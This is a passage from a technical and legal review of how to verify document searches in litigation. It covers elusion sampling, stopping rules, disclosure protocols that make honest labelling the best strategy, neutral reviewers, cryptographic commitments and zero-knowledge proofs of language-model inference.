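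If a random sample of 299 excluded documents contains no responsive ones, we can say with 95% confidence that elusion, the share of excluded documents that are responsive, is no more than 1%. A search with elusion slightly above 1% has about a 5% chance of passing this test by luck. If the party runs the test ten times without improving the search, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. An honest party's search should improve between tests, so its risk of passing by luck is lower. But a party that does not want to improve its search can keep drawing samples until one passes and report only that one.

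The same problem affects a review that stops as soon as its estimated recall reaches a target. Lewis and colleagues illustrate this with a collection in which every document is relevant and the goal is to find half. Before the review, someone chooses 10 documents at random, and the review stops when it has found five of them. On average, it will have found only about 45% of the collection by then.

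A party that repeats the test needs to draw a new sample each time. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that it can use the labels from a failed test to improve its search, but not to certify the improved search. The party should also decide beforehand how many tests it may run, and make each one stricter. If it plans five tests at 99% confidence, the total risk of passing by luck is at most 5%, and each sample grows from 299 documents to 459. The Broiler Chicken order provides for repeated validation without this adjustment, but the requesting party receives the results of every round, so it would at least know how many there had been.

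### Stopping rules with a guarantee

Lewis and colleagues propose a rule for continuous active learning (CAL) that avoids this bias. Before the review begins, people label randomly chosen documents until they find a set number of responsive ones. A separate team then conducts the review. The rule fixes in advance how many of those sampled responsive documents the review must find before it can stop.

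To guarantee at least 80% recall with 95% confidence from a sample of 14 responsive documents, the review must find all 14. A review with 80% recall has a 0.8^14, or 4.4%, chance of finding all 14, and a worse review has a smaller chance. With a larger sample, the review can miss some. It must find 28 of 30, 135 of 158, or 380 of 457. Because these numbers are fixed before the review starts, the team can check its progress as often as it likes without weakening the guarantee.

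A larger sample takes more work to label but usually makes the whole review cheaper. With only 14 sampled documents, the review may have to continue long after reaching 80% recall, because the last of them could turn up almost anywhere. In one of Lewis and colleagues' test cases, the highest cost with 14 sampled documents was 14 times the highest cost with 30.

A reluctant producing party has another reason to prefer a large sample. Lewis and colleagues observe that a litigant who would like to hand over nothing, but must hand over 80% of the relevant documents, is no happier if its lawyers deliver 90%. With a sample of 457 documents, the review would typically stop at a recall of around 83%, close to the required 80%.

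The rule also works only if the review team does not know which documents are in the sample. A team that knew could make sure to find 135 of the 158 and then stop, whatever its recall on the rest. The requesting party has to trust whoever keeps the list of sampled documents. The rule also assumes the sample is labeled correctly.

A confidence sequence makes an elusion test more flexible than an ordinary 95% interval, which is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, construct a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that with high probability all contain the true value. A reviewer could therefore read excluded documents one at a time, stop early if few were responsive, and continue if something worrying appeared. Election officials have a similar problem when they check ballots to confirm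 a result, and *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) mentions vote auditing as a practical use. But if the producing party retrains its model, the excluded set changes and the old sequence no longer applies to it. The method also doesn't make 50 hidden documents much easier to find, because the minimum of 16,200 already allows for a tester who decides when to stop during sampling.

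These methods all count documents without considering what is in them. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) makes this criticism of current stopping rules in general, and researchers who review medical studies have begun to try alternatives. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) tested a rule that stops when the studies found are enough to decide whether a diagnostic test meets a chosen standard of accuracy. Over 135 such questions, the rule found 31% to 42% of the relevant studies on average, but reached the same conclusion as the full evidence in 93% to 97% of cases.

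The medical reviewers wanted the answer themselves, so they had no reason to stop while an inconvenient study might still be missing. In a lawsuit, the producing party would decide, based only on the documents it had already found, when its opponent had seen enough.

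## Protocols that make honest labelling the best strategy

A random sample is likely to miss a few hidden documents because they could be anywhere in the excluded set. Finding them would be much easier if responsive and non-responsive documents fell on opposite sides of a simple boundary. At least one hidden document would then lie beside the boundary implied by the false labels, and the requesting party could detect the mislabelling by reading a few documents there. Three papers by overlapping groups of computer scientists use this idea to design protocols, which are rules for who labels which documents and who sees them. Under the right assumptions, a producing party that mislabels documents discloses more than one that labels them honestly.

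### The critical points protocol

The protocol that Dong and colleagues proposed in 2022 relies on a trusted third party, such as a court or an email provider, that holds all the documents and does the calculations but doesn't judge what is relevant. Software first turns each document into a list of numbers, such as how often each word appears. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the document responsive if the total is above a cutoff. Dong and colleagues assume that some linear classifier labels every document correctly, although nobody has to know in advance which one.

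The protocol has six steps:

1. The producing party gives the third party every document and reports which ones are responsive. The third party provisionally treats the rest as non-responsive.
2. The third party checks whether any linear classifier fits these labels. If none does, it sends the requesting party the whole collection and the protocol ends.
3. The third party takes each supposedly non-responsive document in turn and changes its label to responsive, leaving all the other labels alone. If some linear classifier still fits, the document is a critical point.
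4. The third party sends the requesting party the supposedly responsive documents and the critical points.
5. The requesting party labels them. If the two sides disagree about a document, a court decides.
6. The third party sends the requesting party any other document that could still be responsive, given the labels settled in step 5.

Suppose each document has just one number, a relevance score. The documents scoring 7.2, 8 and 9 are responsive, and those scoring 6.5, 5 and 3 are not.

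If the producing party labels all six honestly, the only critical point is 6.5. A cutoff of 6 would make the document at 6.5 responsive without changing any other label, but no cutoff could make the document at 5 responsive and leave the one at 6.5 non-responsive. The requesting party reads the document at 6.5 and agrees that it is irrelevant. The cutoff must therefore be above 6.5, so the documents at 5 and 3 are also non-responsive and stay private.

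Now suppose the producing party hides the document at 7.2 by reporting only 8 and 9. The critical point is then 7.2. The requesting party reads that document and labels it responsive, and the court agrees. The requesting party now has three responsive documents and no confirmed non-responsive one, so the cutoff could be anywhere below 7.2, and the third party has to release everything. The producing party has failed to hide the document and has exposed three irrelevant documents instead of one.

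Other false reports don't help either:

| Documents reported as responsive | Critical points | Irrelevant documents disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2, 8 and 9 (the truth) | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 8 and 9 | 7.2 | 6.5, 5 and 3 |
| 7.2 and 9 | None, because no cutoff fits the report | 6.5, 5 and 3 |
| None | 9 and 3, because either end could be the responsive one | 6.5, 5 and 3 |
| 6.5, 7.2, 8 and 9 | 5 | 6.5 and 5 |

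Dong and colleagues prove that the protocol has four properties whenever a linear classifier fits the true labels. The requesting party receives every responsive document. An honest producing party discloses the fewest irrelevant documents possible. The producing party can never disclose less by lying. A computer can do the calculations in a reasonable time.

Complete recall follows from step 6, where the third party releases every document that at least one classifier fitting the settled labels would mark as responsive. The settled labels are correct, so the true classifier fits them. The third party therefore releases every responsive document that the requesting party does not already have.

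No protocol with complete recall can show fewer irrelevant documents, because the correct labels of all the other documents don't settle whether a critical point is responsive, so the requesting party has to see it. The critical points are also enough. If the non-responsive documents form a cloud facing the responsive ones, the critical points are the corners of the cloud on that side. A flat boundary can't move far enough into the cloud to put another document on the responsive side without first passing a corner. Once the requesting party has confirmed that every corner is irrelevant, it knows that the documents behind them are irrelevant too, without reading them.

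Honesty is the best strategy because each settled label rules out some classifiers, leaving fewer documents that could be responsive. An honest report settles the responsive documents and all the critical points at once, so the third party has nothing more to release. After a false report, the requesting party receives at least the same documents and often more. It receives the responsive documents either way, so the producing party can only affect how many irrelevant ones it receives with them.

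In the earlier example, a random sample had only an 8% chance of including any of the 50 hidden documents. If a single cutoff score perfectly separated relevant documents from irrelevant ones, this protocol would be certain to catch the lie. This is consistent with the proof that any reliable test must read thousands of documents, because that proof allowed the hidden documents to be anywhere.

In a large collection, the two sides can run the protocol on a random sample. The requesting party trains a classifier on the documents it receives, and the third party applies it to the rest of the collection. Dong and colleagues prove that if the requesting party uses a support vector machine, it gets exactly the classifier it would have trained on the whole labeled sample, even though it has seen only some of the sample's irrelevant documents. A support vector machine places the boundary as far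 as possible from the nearest documents on either side, so documents farther back have no effect on it. The classifier can still make mistakes on documents outside the sample, so the guarantee of complete recall does not extend to the full collection.

### When no boundary fits

Honest labelling can be the worse strategy if no linear classifier fits the true labels. Suppose the responsive documents in the small example are 9, 8 and 5, perhaps because the one at 5 calls an accident an "unfortunate situation". No cutoff separates these from the irrelevant documents, so if the producing party labels them honestly, the requesting party receives the whole collection, including three irrelevant documents. If the producing party reports only 9 and 8 as responsive, the critical point is the document at 7.2, which it must disclose. The requesting party agrees that this document is irrelevant, and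 the protocol ends. The producing party has disclosed one irrelevant document instead of three and hidden the responsive document at 5.

The third party can't detect this, because it can check only whether a classifier fits the reported labels, not the true ones. Honest mistakes are also a problem, because a reviewer who accidentally rejected the document at 8 in the original example would cause the release of the whole collection.

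*Error-Tolerant E-Discovery Protocols* (Dong, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single check at the boundary with random checks that become sparser farther from it. The third party runs continuous active learning (CAL), and the producing party labels each batch of top-ranked documents. The third party then finds the cutoff score that fits those labels with the fewest errors. It sends the requesting party every document the producing party marked responsive and every document above the cutoff.

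The third party then works down the documents below the cutoff that the producing party marked non-responsive. It sends the *i*-th one to the requesting party with probability *c*/*i*, or with certainty if *c*/*i* is more than 1. If the requesting party considers one of these documents responsive and the court agrees, the third party releases the whole batch.

These probabilities spread the checks evenly over blocks that double in size, so the third party checks about as many documents between the 50th and 100th places as between the 500th and 1,000th. Checks have to be dense near the cutoff because a party can shift it slightly by mislabelling only a few documents, but they can be sparse far below it because a large shift requires mislabelling many.

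Some disclosure of irrelevant documents is unavoidable. Suppose the producing party reports only the top-ranked document as responsive. It could be hiding a block of responsive documents at rank 2, ranks 3 to 4, 5 to 8, 9 to 16, and so on. To rule out every block, the requesting party has to see at least one document from each, or about ten documents in a batch of 1,000. Dong and colleagues use this argument to prove that any protocol that always matches the recall of the best cutoff must sometimes disclose a number of irrelevant documents that grows with the logarithm of the batch size.

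Let *e* be the number of errors that the best possible cutoff makes on the true labels, *R* the number of responsive documents in the batch, and *N* the number of non-responsive ones. The tolerance *k* determines how much worse than the best cutoff the producing party's implied cutoff can be before the protocol is likely to catch it. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, whatever the producing party reports,

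recall ≥ 1 − (*e* + *k* − 1) / *R*

If the producing party labels honestly, the expected number of irrelevant documents disclosed is at most

(2 + 2*e*/*k*) × ln *N* × ln(1/*δ*) + *e*

Take a batch of 900 non-responsive and 100 responsive documents, with a best cutoff that makes 10 errors and a failure probability *δ* of 0.01. A lower tolerance guarantees better recall but requires more disclosure:

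| Tolerance *k* | Guaranteed recall | Upper limit on expected irrelevant disclosures | Chance of checking the 500th document below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81% | 135 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 90% | 699 | 20% |

The limits on disclosure are cautious. The actual sampling probabilities add up to about 90 to 100 irrelevant documents for *k* = 10 and 320 to 330 for *k* = 1. Even so, with *k* = 1 the requesting party would see more than a third of the irrelevant documents in the batch.

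### What a party could still hide

Under the guarantee of 90% recall, a dishonest party can withhold up to ten of the 100 responsive documents, and it can choose the ten that would hurt it most. With *k* = 1, it can hide one responsive document for every irrelevant document that the best cutoff wrongly includes, in addition to the responsive documents that the cutoff misses.

Dong and colleagues examine whether hiding documents is worthwhile for a producing party that would disclose up to *v* irrelevant documents to keep one responsive document hidden. They prove that the party's best strategy is mostly honest if the batch contains more than *v* irrelevant documents for every responsive one. The ratio in the example is nine to one, so the result covers only a party that would disclose fewer than nine irrelevant documents to hide a responsive one. Qualcomm handed over 1.2 million pages of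 marginal relevance, so having to disclose nine irrelevant documents would hardly have deterred it from hiding a responsive one.

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that even a party covered by the result might hide responsive documents with unusually low scores. With *k* = 10, a party that hid the 500th document below the cutoff would have a 3.7% chance of having to release roughly 800 more irrelevant documents. That averages out to about 30 irrelevant documents, a small penalty for withholding a document that could decide the case.

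The paper also describes a more lenient protocol, in which the producing party reports a cutoff and labels only the documents above it. The third party releases the rest of the batch only if it finds enough responsive documents below the cutoff to show that the cutoff was wrong. This protocol guarantees a recall of at least 1 − 3*e*/*R*, or 70% in the example. It limits disclosure to about 1,600 irrelevant documents, but the batch contains only 900, so the limit has no effect.

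### A test with an honest producing party

Dong and colleagues tried both versions on two requests from the Text Retrieval Conference's 2009 Legal Track, using a collection of 723,537 documents. Matter 201 asked for documents about the company's prepay transactions, and 2,154 were responsive. Matter 202 asked for documents about transactions that the company had described as complying with certain accounting standards, and 8,734 were responsive.

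The simulated third party ran CAL for up to 30 rounds of 1,000 documents. For comparison, Dong and colleagues used a simple arrangement in which the requesting party sees every document that reviewers label. This also prevents the producing party from lying about those documents, but it keeps none of them private.

| Protocol | Recall compared with showing everything reviewed | Irrelevant documents disclosed |
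|---|---|---|
| Producing party labels every document, *k* = 1 | The same | Up to 50% fewer |
| Producing party reports a cutoff | At most 10% lower | Up to 75% fewer |

These savings are substantial, but the remaining disclosure can still be large. Matter 201 had 30,000 reviewed documents, of which at most 2,154 were responsive, so showing all 30,000 would disclose at least 27,846 irrelevant documents. A 75% reduction would still leave about 7,000 disclosed. The Broiler Chicken order avoids this disclosure, but only by relying on the producing party's own expert.

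The producing party in the simulation always reported the true labels or the best cutoff, so the experiment measured the burden the protocols place on an honest party and did not test whether they catch a dishonest one. Recall is equal in the first row because a truthful party supplies the same labels as the comparison arrangement. With *k* = 1 and batches of 1,000, the proof that honesty is mostly the best strategy also applies only if the best cutoff makes at most four errors per batch.

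The recall guarantees cover each batch separately, and Dong and colleagues have none for the whole search. After 30 rounds, about 96% of the collection had never been in a batch, so nobody had checked it. A dishonest party could try to exploit this by mislabeling a few early documents on a sensitive subject. The model might then rank the rest of that subject too low to reach a later batch.

### How many documents the requesting party must see

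The critical points protocol discloses as few non-responsive documents as possible, but the minimum can be all of them. Suppose every document contains a word that appears in no other. A linear classifier can then change one document's label without changing the others by giving that word a large weight, so every non-responsive document is a critical point. This could easily happen in a small collection, since a few thousand documents can contain 30,000 or more different words (Joachims, 2001, *A Statistical Learning Model of Text Classification for Support Vector Machines*). The large vocabulary that helps a linear classifier fit the true labels also lets it fit many false ones.

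Bhandari and Shan (2025), in *Verifying Classification with Limited Disclosure*, measure the problem with the Leave-One-Out dimension. For a family of possible classifiers, this is the size of the largest group of documents in which, for each document, some classifier in the family marks that document responsive and all the others in the group non-responsive. The dimension is two for documents with a single score, because a cutoff can isolate the highest or the lowest document in a group but not one in the middle.

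Their protocol works with any family of classifiers, including those with curved or irregular boundaries. The third party again tests each supposedly non-responsive document by changing its label. If no classifier in the family fits the result, the third party now drops the document from all later tests.

This change matters when a company has several copies of the same email. Suppose two identical documents score 6.5 in the original example. Under the 2022 rule, neither copy is critical, because no cutoff can separate it from the other. The requesting party would receive no confirmed irrelevant document, and the last step would release the whole collection even though the producing party had been honest. Bhandari and Shan's third party drops the first copy and then finds that the second is critical, so the requesting party needs to see only the second. The new rule also handles different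 documents that no classifier in the family can separate, which removing exact duplicates beforehand would not do.

The proof that the protocol catches every lie relies on the order of the tests. Suppose the producing party hid several responsive documents and the third party dropped all of them. When the third party tested the last one, it had already dropped the others, so every remaining document marked non-responsive really was non-responsive. The true classifier would have fitted the changed label, and the third party would have kept the document. At least one hidden document must therefore reach the requesting party. If the court confirms that this document is responsive, the third party releases everything.

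An honest party discloses at most k irrelevant documents, where k is the Leave-One-Out dimension. Bhandari and Shan also show that this bound is nearly the best possible, because for some collections any protocol with complete recall must disclose at least k − 1 irrelevant documents.

For linear classifiers, the dimension depends on how clearly the boundary separates the documents. Picture each document as an arrow from a central point, with the boundary as a flat surface through that point. The margin is the sine of the smallest angle between any arrow and the surface. If the margin *γ* is greater than 1/3, the number of irrelevant documents disclosed is at most

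(2 + 2*γ*) / (3*γ* − 1)

| Margin | Smallest angle from the boundary | Irrelevant documents an honest party may have to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30° | At most 6 |
| 0.4 | 23.6° | At most 14 |
| 0.34 | 19.9° | At most 134 |
| 1/3 | 19.5° | In the worst case, a number proportional to the length of each document's list of numbers |
| Below 1/3 | Less than 19.5° | In the worst case, a number that grows exponentially with that length |

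With a margin of 0.5, six disclosures are enough whether the collection has a thousand documents or a billion.

A simple construction shows what goes wrong at 1/3. Every document has a component of 1/√3 in one shared direction, as if they all had the same email footer, and a component of √(2/3) in a direction of its own. A classifier can isolate one document with a weight of −1/√3 on the shared direction and √(2/3) on that document's own direction. The chosen document scores −1/3 + 2/3 = 1/3, and every other document scores −1/3. Since this works for any of the documents, the requesting party might have to see them all. Below 1/3, the documents' own directions only need to be nearly perpendicular, and a high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many such directions.

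Bhandari and Shan extend the result to classifiers that make mistakes. If at most *L* documents fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, recall is at least 1 − *L*/*R*. An honest party then discloses at most

(2 + 2*L*)(1 + *γ*) / (3*γ* − 1)

For 100 responsive documents, ten errors and a margin of 0.5, this guarantees 90% recall with at most 66 irrelevant documents. The 2024 protocol had a limit of 699 for the same recall, but it did not require a wide margin. Bhandari and Shan's version also requires a program that can find the best classifier when none is perfect. Computer scientists believe this is very hard for linear classifiers with many dimensions.

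The protocols also reduce the penalty for honest mistakes. If the requesting party finds a wrong label, the producing party corrects it and the protocol starts again, until the requesting party finds no errors in a round. If each round discloses up to *d* irrelevant documents and the requesting party finds *E* errors overall, Bhandari and Shan give *d* × *E* as the limit on the total number of irrelevant documents disclosed. This seems to leave out the final round, which also discloses documents, so *d* × (*E* + 1) is safer. With up to six irrelevant documents per round and 20 errors, that limit is 126.

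This makes the protocol much more practical, since one mistake by a tired reviewer could no longer expose the whole collection. It also reduces the penalty for lying. That hardly matters when a classifier fits perfectly, because every hidden document is eventually disclosed. But if the protocol has to allow for errors, a party can try to hide a document and, if the requesting party finds it, correct the label and disclose a few more irrelevant documents.

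### Whether real documents fit the model

The text models in common use probably have margins too small for the favorable results. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) treats a margin of 0.1, under a slightly different definition, as roughly standard for embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent documents. Margins may be even smaller when documents are represented by word counts. Joachims gives a formula for the margin that a linear classifier can achieve on idealized documents. For his illustrative example, it guarantees only about 0.026 on Bhandari and Shan's scale, although the true margin could be larger.

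The exponential growth describes the worst case, so a small margin does not necessarily mean that the requesting party must see every document. When Dong and colleagues generated artificial documents with 100 numbers each and forced a linear classifier to fit them, about 7% of the irrelevant documents were critical points. They could not run the critical points protocol on the Legal Track collection because each document had hundreds of thousands of numbers, which made the calculation too large.

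Shorter lists are easier to compute with but may not separate the right documents. Weller and colleagues calculate that each document in a collection of a million needs a list of at least 3,296 numbers to separate every possible group of 1,000 documents by a margin of 0.1. They say most embeddings for web-scale search have fewer than 1,000 numbers, and the largest in research have about 4,096. A lawsuit needs a boundary around only one group, so a shorter list might work, but nobody can confirm that without knowing the true labels.

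A responsive document surrounded by irrelevant ones is especially easy to miss. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), a survey of search methods, describes documents that can't be the closest match to any query because of where they sit among the others. A critical points protocol would treat such a document as safely behind the boundary, so nobody on the requesting side would read it.

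Whoever chooses the representation can also influence the result. If the software can't read scanned pages, for example, it may give them all the same list of numbers, and no classifier can then separate the important ones from the rest. The third party could reduce the risk of manipulation by creating the lists itself from the original files, but the two sides could still disagree about which software it should use.

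### Disputed labels and missing documents

The protocols also assume that each document has a correct label that a court can determine. But Cormack and Grossman found that in Redgrave's opioid test, the expert rejected 61% of the documents that the first-pass reviewers considered responsive. Critical points are likely to be even more contentious than ordinary documents, because they are the irrelevant documents that most resemble relevant ones.

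Under the strict protocols, the requesting party has a strong reason to dispute labels, because winning one dispute may give it the entire collection. Suppose there are 14 critical points, each with a 10% chance that a judge would side with the requesting party even though the producing party had labeled it in good faith. The chance of at least one such ruling is 1 − 0.9^14, or 77%. Bhandari and Shan want the court to intervene sparingly because rulings are slow and expensive. Correcting errors gradually, as they propose, would also greatly reduce the stakes of each ruling.

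None of these protocols can detect a document that never reaches the third party. Dong and colleagues rightly argue that handing over everything leaves less room for excuses than handing over only what is relevant, because a lawyer can't defend an omission by saying the document seemed irrelevant. But if the producing party deletes the document at 7.2 or fails to collect it, the critical point is 6.5, the requesting party agrees that the document at that point is irrelevant, and the protocol ends normally.

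Even an honest party may not know what "everything" includes. Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts* reports that the July 2026 order in *James v. Cerebras Systems* had to set rules for hyperlinked files and short messages. The 2024 paper also assumes that the remaining documents are not privileged, so the producing party might remove privileged documents before the protocol starts. If so, the protocol would not prevent excessive privilege claims like Apple's.

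Two related papers do not remove these assumptions. *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026) describes software that releases only the records a request needs. In its litigation example, the software finds messages linked to a particular contract, checks their dates, and blocks lawyer-client material. It relies on existing tags to identify the contract, the messages and the privileged records, so a party that controls the tags can still hide a document. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) shows how to verify certain data analyses with far fewer samples than the analyses themselves required. But the verifier must draw its own samples, and a requesting party has no independent access to its opponent's documents.

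### A partial use in court

A court could use the 2024 sampling rule to choose which documents to check without relying on the full guarantee. According to Paul Hastings, a judge ordered a company on July 2, 2026 to produce a random sample of the training documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive, after the Federal Trade Commission objected to the scope of its production. Most documents in a random sample are likely to be plainly irrelevant. The 2024 rule would focus on documents just below the cutoff, where honest mistakes are most likely, but would also include some far below it.

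A producing party might volunteer to show documents around the cutoff if the alternative were a larger disclosure. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) proposes that courts first establish the minimum access a party needs to make or contest a claim, then let the producing party offer an equivalent that it considers less risky. Showing documents around the cutoff could qualify when the dispute is about how reviewers applied a known standard, but it would be a poor substitute when the requesting party suspects that a damaging document uses unusual language, because the model may have ranked that document near the bottom.

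## Neutral readers and cryptographic proofs

Even a few documents near the cutoff may reveal something the requesting party had no right to learn. To avoid this, a neutral person could read the excluded documents instead, or the producing party could prove mathematically that its software ran as stated. Since 2025, computer scientists have also proposed that an AI model read private documents inside sealed hardware and release only its verdict.

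### Judges, special masters and experts

The litigation over Merck's painkiller Vioxx shows how much neutral readers can get through. Merck claimed that about 30,000 documents, nearly 500,000 pages, were privileged. *Application of Zero-Knowledge Proof in Resolving Disputes of Privileged Documents in E-Discovery* (Cui, 2019) reports that the judge read all of them in two weeks, more than 2,000 a day. The judge ruled inconsistently, finding one copy of a document privileged but not its exact duplicates. The appeals court suggested reading a representative sample instead. Two special masters then spent three months on about 2,600 documents, at a cost of $400,000, or roughly $154 per document.

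An elusion test should cost less per document than a privilege review, because deciding whether a document is responsive usually takes less legal analysis than deciding whether it is privileged. At 25 documents an hour, a neutral reader could label a sample of 1,500 in 60 hours. But a good chance of finding at least one of 50 hidden documents requires a sample of 52,000, which would cost about $8 million at the Vioxx rate.

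| Neutral reader | Cost and capacity | Best placed to judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | No separate fee, but little time; 30,000 documents in two weeks in Vioxx, with inconsistent results | Privilege and other legal questions | Knows the facts less well than either side |
| Special master | The parties usually pay; about 2,600 documents in three months in Vioxx | Legal questions, or statistics if chosen for that | Too expensive for more than a sample |
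| Expert both sides accept | A negotiated fee; a few thousand documents is realistic | Whether documents are responsive, and how the software worked | Cannot order anyone to produce a document |

The Broiler Chicken order lets the producing party choose who labels the sample. An expert whom both sides accept would remove that weakness, and the requesting party could also tell the expert which people, dates and events to look for. However, an outsider may not realize that an email about an "air truck" concerns the system at issue. The producing party's engineers would know, but their employer has little reason to tell the expert.

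### Fixing the collection

A neutral reader's sample is useful only if the producing party can't swap documents after learning which ones the reader will check. A cryptographic commitment prevents this. In *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2022) compare a commitment to locking a paper in a box and giving the box to someone else while keeping the key, so that the recipient can't read the paper and the owner can no longer change it.

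Software can make a commitment by computing a short fingerprint of a file together with a secret random number. Changing one comma produces a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint. The random number stops the recipient from testing guesses about the file's contents. To commit to a million documents, the software fingerprints each one, then fingerprints each pair of fingerprints, and repeats this until only one remains. The producing party gives its opponent that last fingerprint. The producing party can later prove that a document was in the collection by revealing the document, its random number and about 20 other fingerprints.

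After the producing party has committed to its collection, a judge could choose random document numbers, and the party would have to give the neutral reader exactly those documents. A commitment would also have helped in the Tellermate case, where nobody could tell which sales records had changed after the Browns lost their jobs. With a fingerprint from August 2011, the parties could have detected that a record had changed, but they would have needed a copy to see its earlier contents.

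A producing party can commit to an incomplete collection. But if an email later turns up on someone else's computer, the party must either show that the email was in its committed collection or admit that it wasn't. It can't quietly add the email afterwards and blame the model for missing it.

### What a zero-knowledge proof can show

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about hidden information is true without revealing anything else about that information. Cui gives the example of a woman who wants to convince a color-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colors. The friend shows her one ball, hides both behind his back, and then shows her either the same ball or the other one. She says whether he switched. If the balls were the same color, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million.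 The friend becomes convinced that the colors differ but never learns what they are.

Computer scientists have known since 1986 how to do the same for almost any check that a computer can run on digital data. Bamberger and colleagues describe one method:

1. The two sides write the check as a program made of very simple steps. It outputs 1 if the hidden data pass.
2. The producing party locks each small piece of its data in a digital box and gives the boxes to the requesting party.
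3. The requesting party follows the program by combining the locked boxes. The mathematics lets it combine two boxes into a new one that contains the result of the step, without opening any of them.
4. At the end, the producing party supplies a key that opens only the last box. If the box contains 1, the data passed.

In a document search, the producing party could commit to its collection and its model, then prove that the model, with a stated cutoff, selects exactly the 100,000 documents it handed over. The requesting party would learn nothing about the other 900,000 except that the model scored them below the cutoff. A similar proof could cover keyword culling. LinkedIn could have proved to the subscribers that none of the documents it removed matched any of its 25 search strings, without showing them those documents.

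These proofs would show whether the software ran as stated. But Bamberger and colleagues write that if the producing party runs the proof on false data, the result is meaningless and the proof can't reveal the problem. Qualcomm could have given a valid proof about the databases it searched and still left out the email archives that held the 46,000 documents. Bamberger and colleagues suggest contracts, outside auditors, or court orders backed by penalties for contempt to connect the committed data to the real records.

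Dishonest training labels would also go undetected. A producing party could prove that its model learned from a particular set of labels, but the proof would be equally valid if its lawyers had marked every damaging document non-responsive. A language model reduces this problem because it doesn't need training labels from the case. If both sides agreed on a public model and a prompt before the search, a proof could cover every step from the committed collection to the model's selection. The two sides would still need a labeled sample to check whether the prompt worked.

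Bamberger and colleagues add that the parties must settle the exact statement in advance. This makes later tampering harder, but also makes honest mistakes harder to correct. A party that discovers halfway through that its engineers used a different name for the product would have to agree on a new statement with its opponent and redo the proof.

### Privilege claims

Cui proposes two ways to apply zero-knowledge ideas to privilege disputes. In one, a classifier is run on each disputed document, and the requesting party sees only whether the classifier labels it privileged and with what confidence. If the classifier is trained on documents from the case, the requesting party will want to help train it, which would mean seeing privileged documents. Cui therefore prefers to train classifiers on similar documents from many other cases, such as lawyers' opinions on patents, which tend to follow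 a template. Both sides could then inspect the training documents and the software.

Cui also proposes replacing the sensitive words and numbers in a document while keeping its form. A secret recipe would still look like a recipe, but with different ingredients and quantities.

Neither proposal proves that a document is privileged. The classifier's opinion may be wrong, and the disguised document shows only what kind of document it is. This mattered in Apple's dispute with Epic, where the judge found that Apple had withheld ordinary business documents. A document may look like legal advice because someone copied a lawyer on it. Whether it is legal advice depends on why the people wrote to each other, and replacing the sensitive words may remove the evidence of their reasons. Cui acknowledges that lawyers could abuse broad patterns by labeling all their communications with clients as privileged,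 and that the disguise might not hide enough.

Zero-knowledge proofs work better when the parties can reduce the dispute to a calculation. In one of Bamberger and colleagues' examples, a company accuses a rival of stealing its customer list. The two companies commit to their databases and jointly prove how many records they have in common, without either seeing the other's list. The result still depends on each company committing to its real database.

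### The cost of proving a model's output

Until recently, these proofs were far too slow for a large document search. *DiFR* (2025) cites a general-purpose system that needed about 2,646 seconds for each token (a word or word fragment) produced by a language model with 7 billion parameters. A specialized system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving one pass for each of a million documents would have taken about 25 years.

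Two systems that appeared in November 2026 are much faster:

| System | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose system, cited in 2025 | 7 billion parameters | 2,646 seconds per token |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds per pass |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches on one graphics processor |
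| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one graphics processor |

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve, which Anthropic built with academic and industry partners, proves about 110 tokens per second. At that rate, one processor would need about 108 days to prove the labeling of a million documents averaging 1,024 tokens each, and 20 processors would need less than a week. By default, each proof covers only the next token after the text, which is enough for a label such as "yes" or "no". The proofs would take up almost 19 terabytes. A computer checking 24 at a time, at 21 seconds each, would finish in about ten days.

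Sable can handle longer documents. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reports a cost of 4.4 cents per 4,096-token sequence when one proof covers four sequences. Proofs for a million documents of that length would cost about $44,000, or just over a dollar for each of the 40,000 hours lawyers would need to read them. A conventional TAR classifier does far less arithmetic than a language model, so proofs about it should be cheaper.

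Neither system as built would keep excluded documents secret. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) is about users who wrote the prompt themselves and want to know which model answered them, so FlashProve hides the model from the person checking the proof. In discovery, the documents need hiding, and the model could be public. Sable's proofs reveal some information about the calculation, so Solberg recommends them for open models and auditors. These systems would need adapting before a requesting party could use them, although the underlying mathematics allows a proof to hide the input.

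The producing party would also have to search with a version of the model whose computations the system can prove. Sable replaces the original model with one that uses only whole numbers, and on one test the two versions chose the same next token 86.3% of the time. A recall estimate for the original would therefore not automatically apply to the replacement. Pogorelec notes that FlashProve's developers used a computer to check their security proofs but do not promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match.

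A less demanding method is to check only part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to all of a 7-billion-parameter model's intermediate results takes 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove the same model's output. The checker then examines the results along one path through the model. This gives weaker assurance than a full proof. It also reveals results that depend on the document, so a neutral expert would be a better checker than the opponent.

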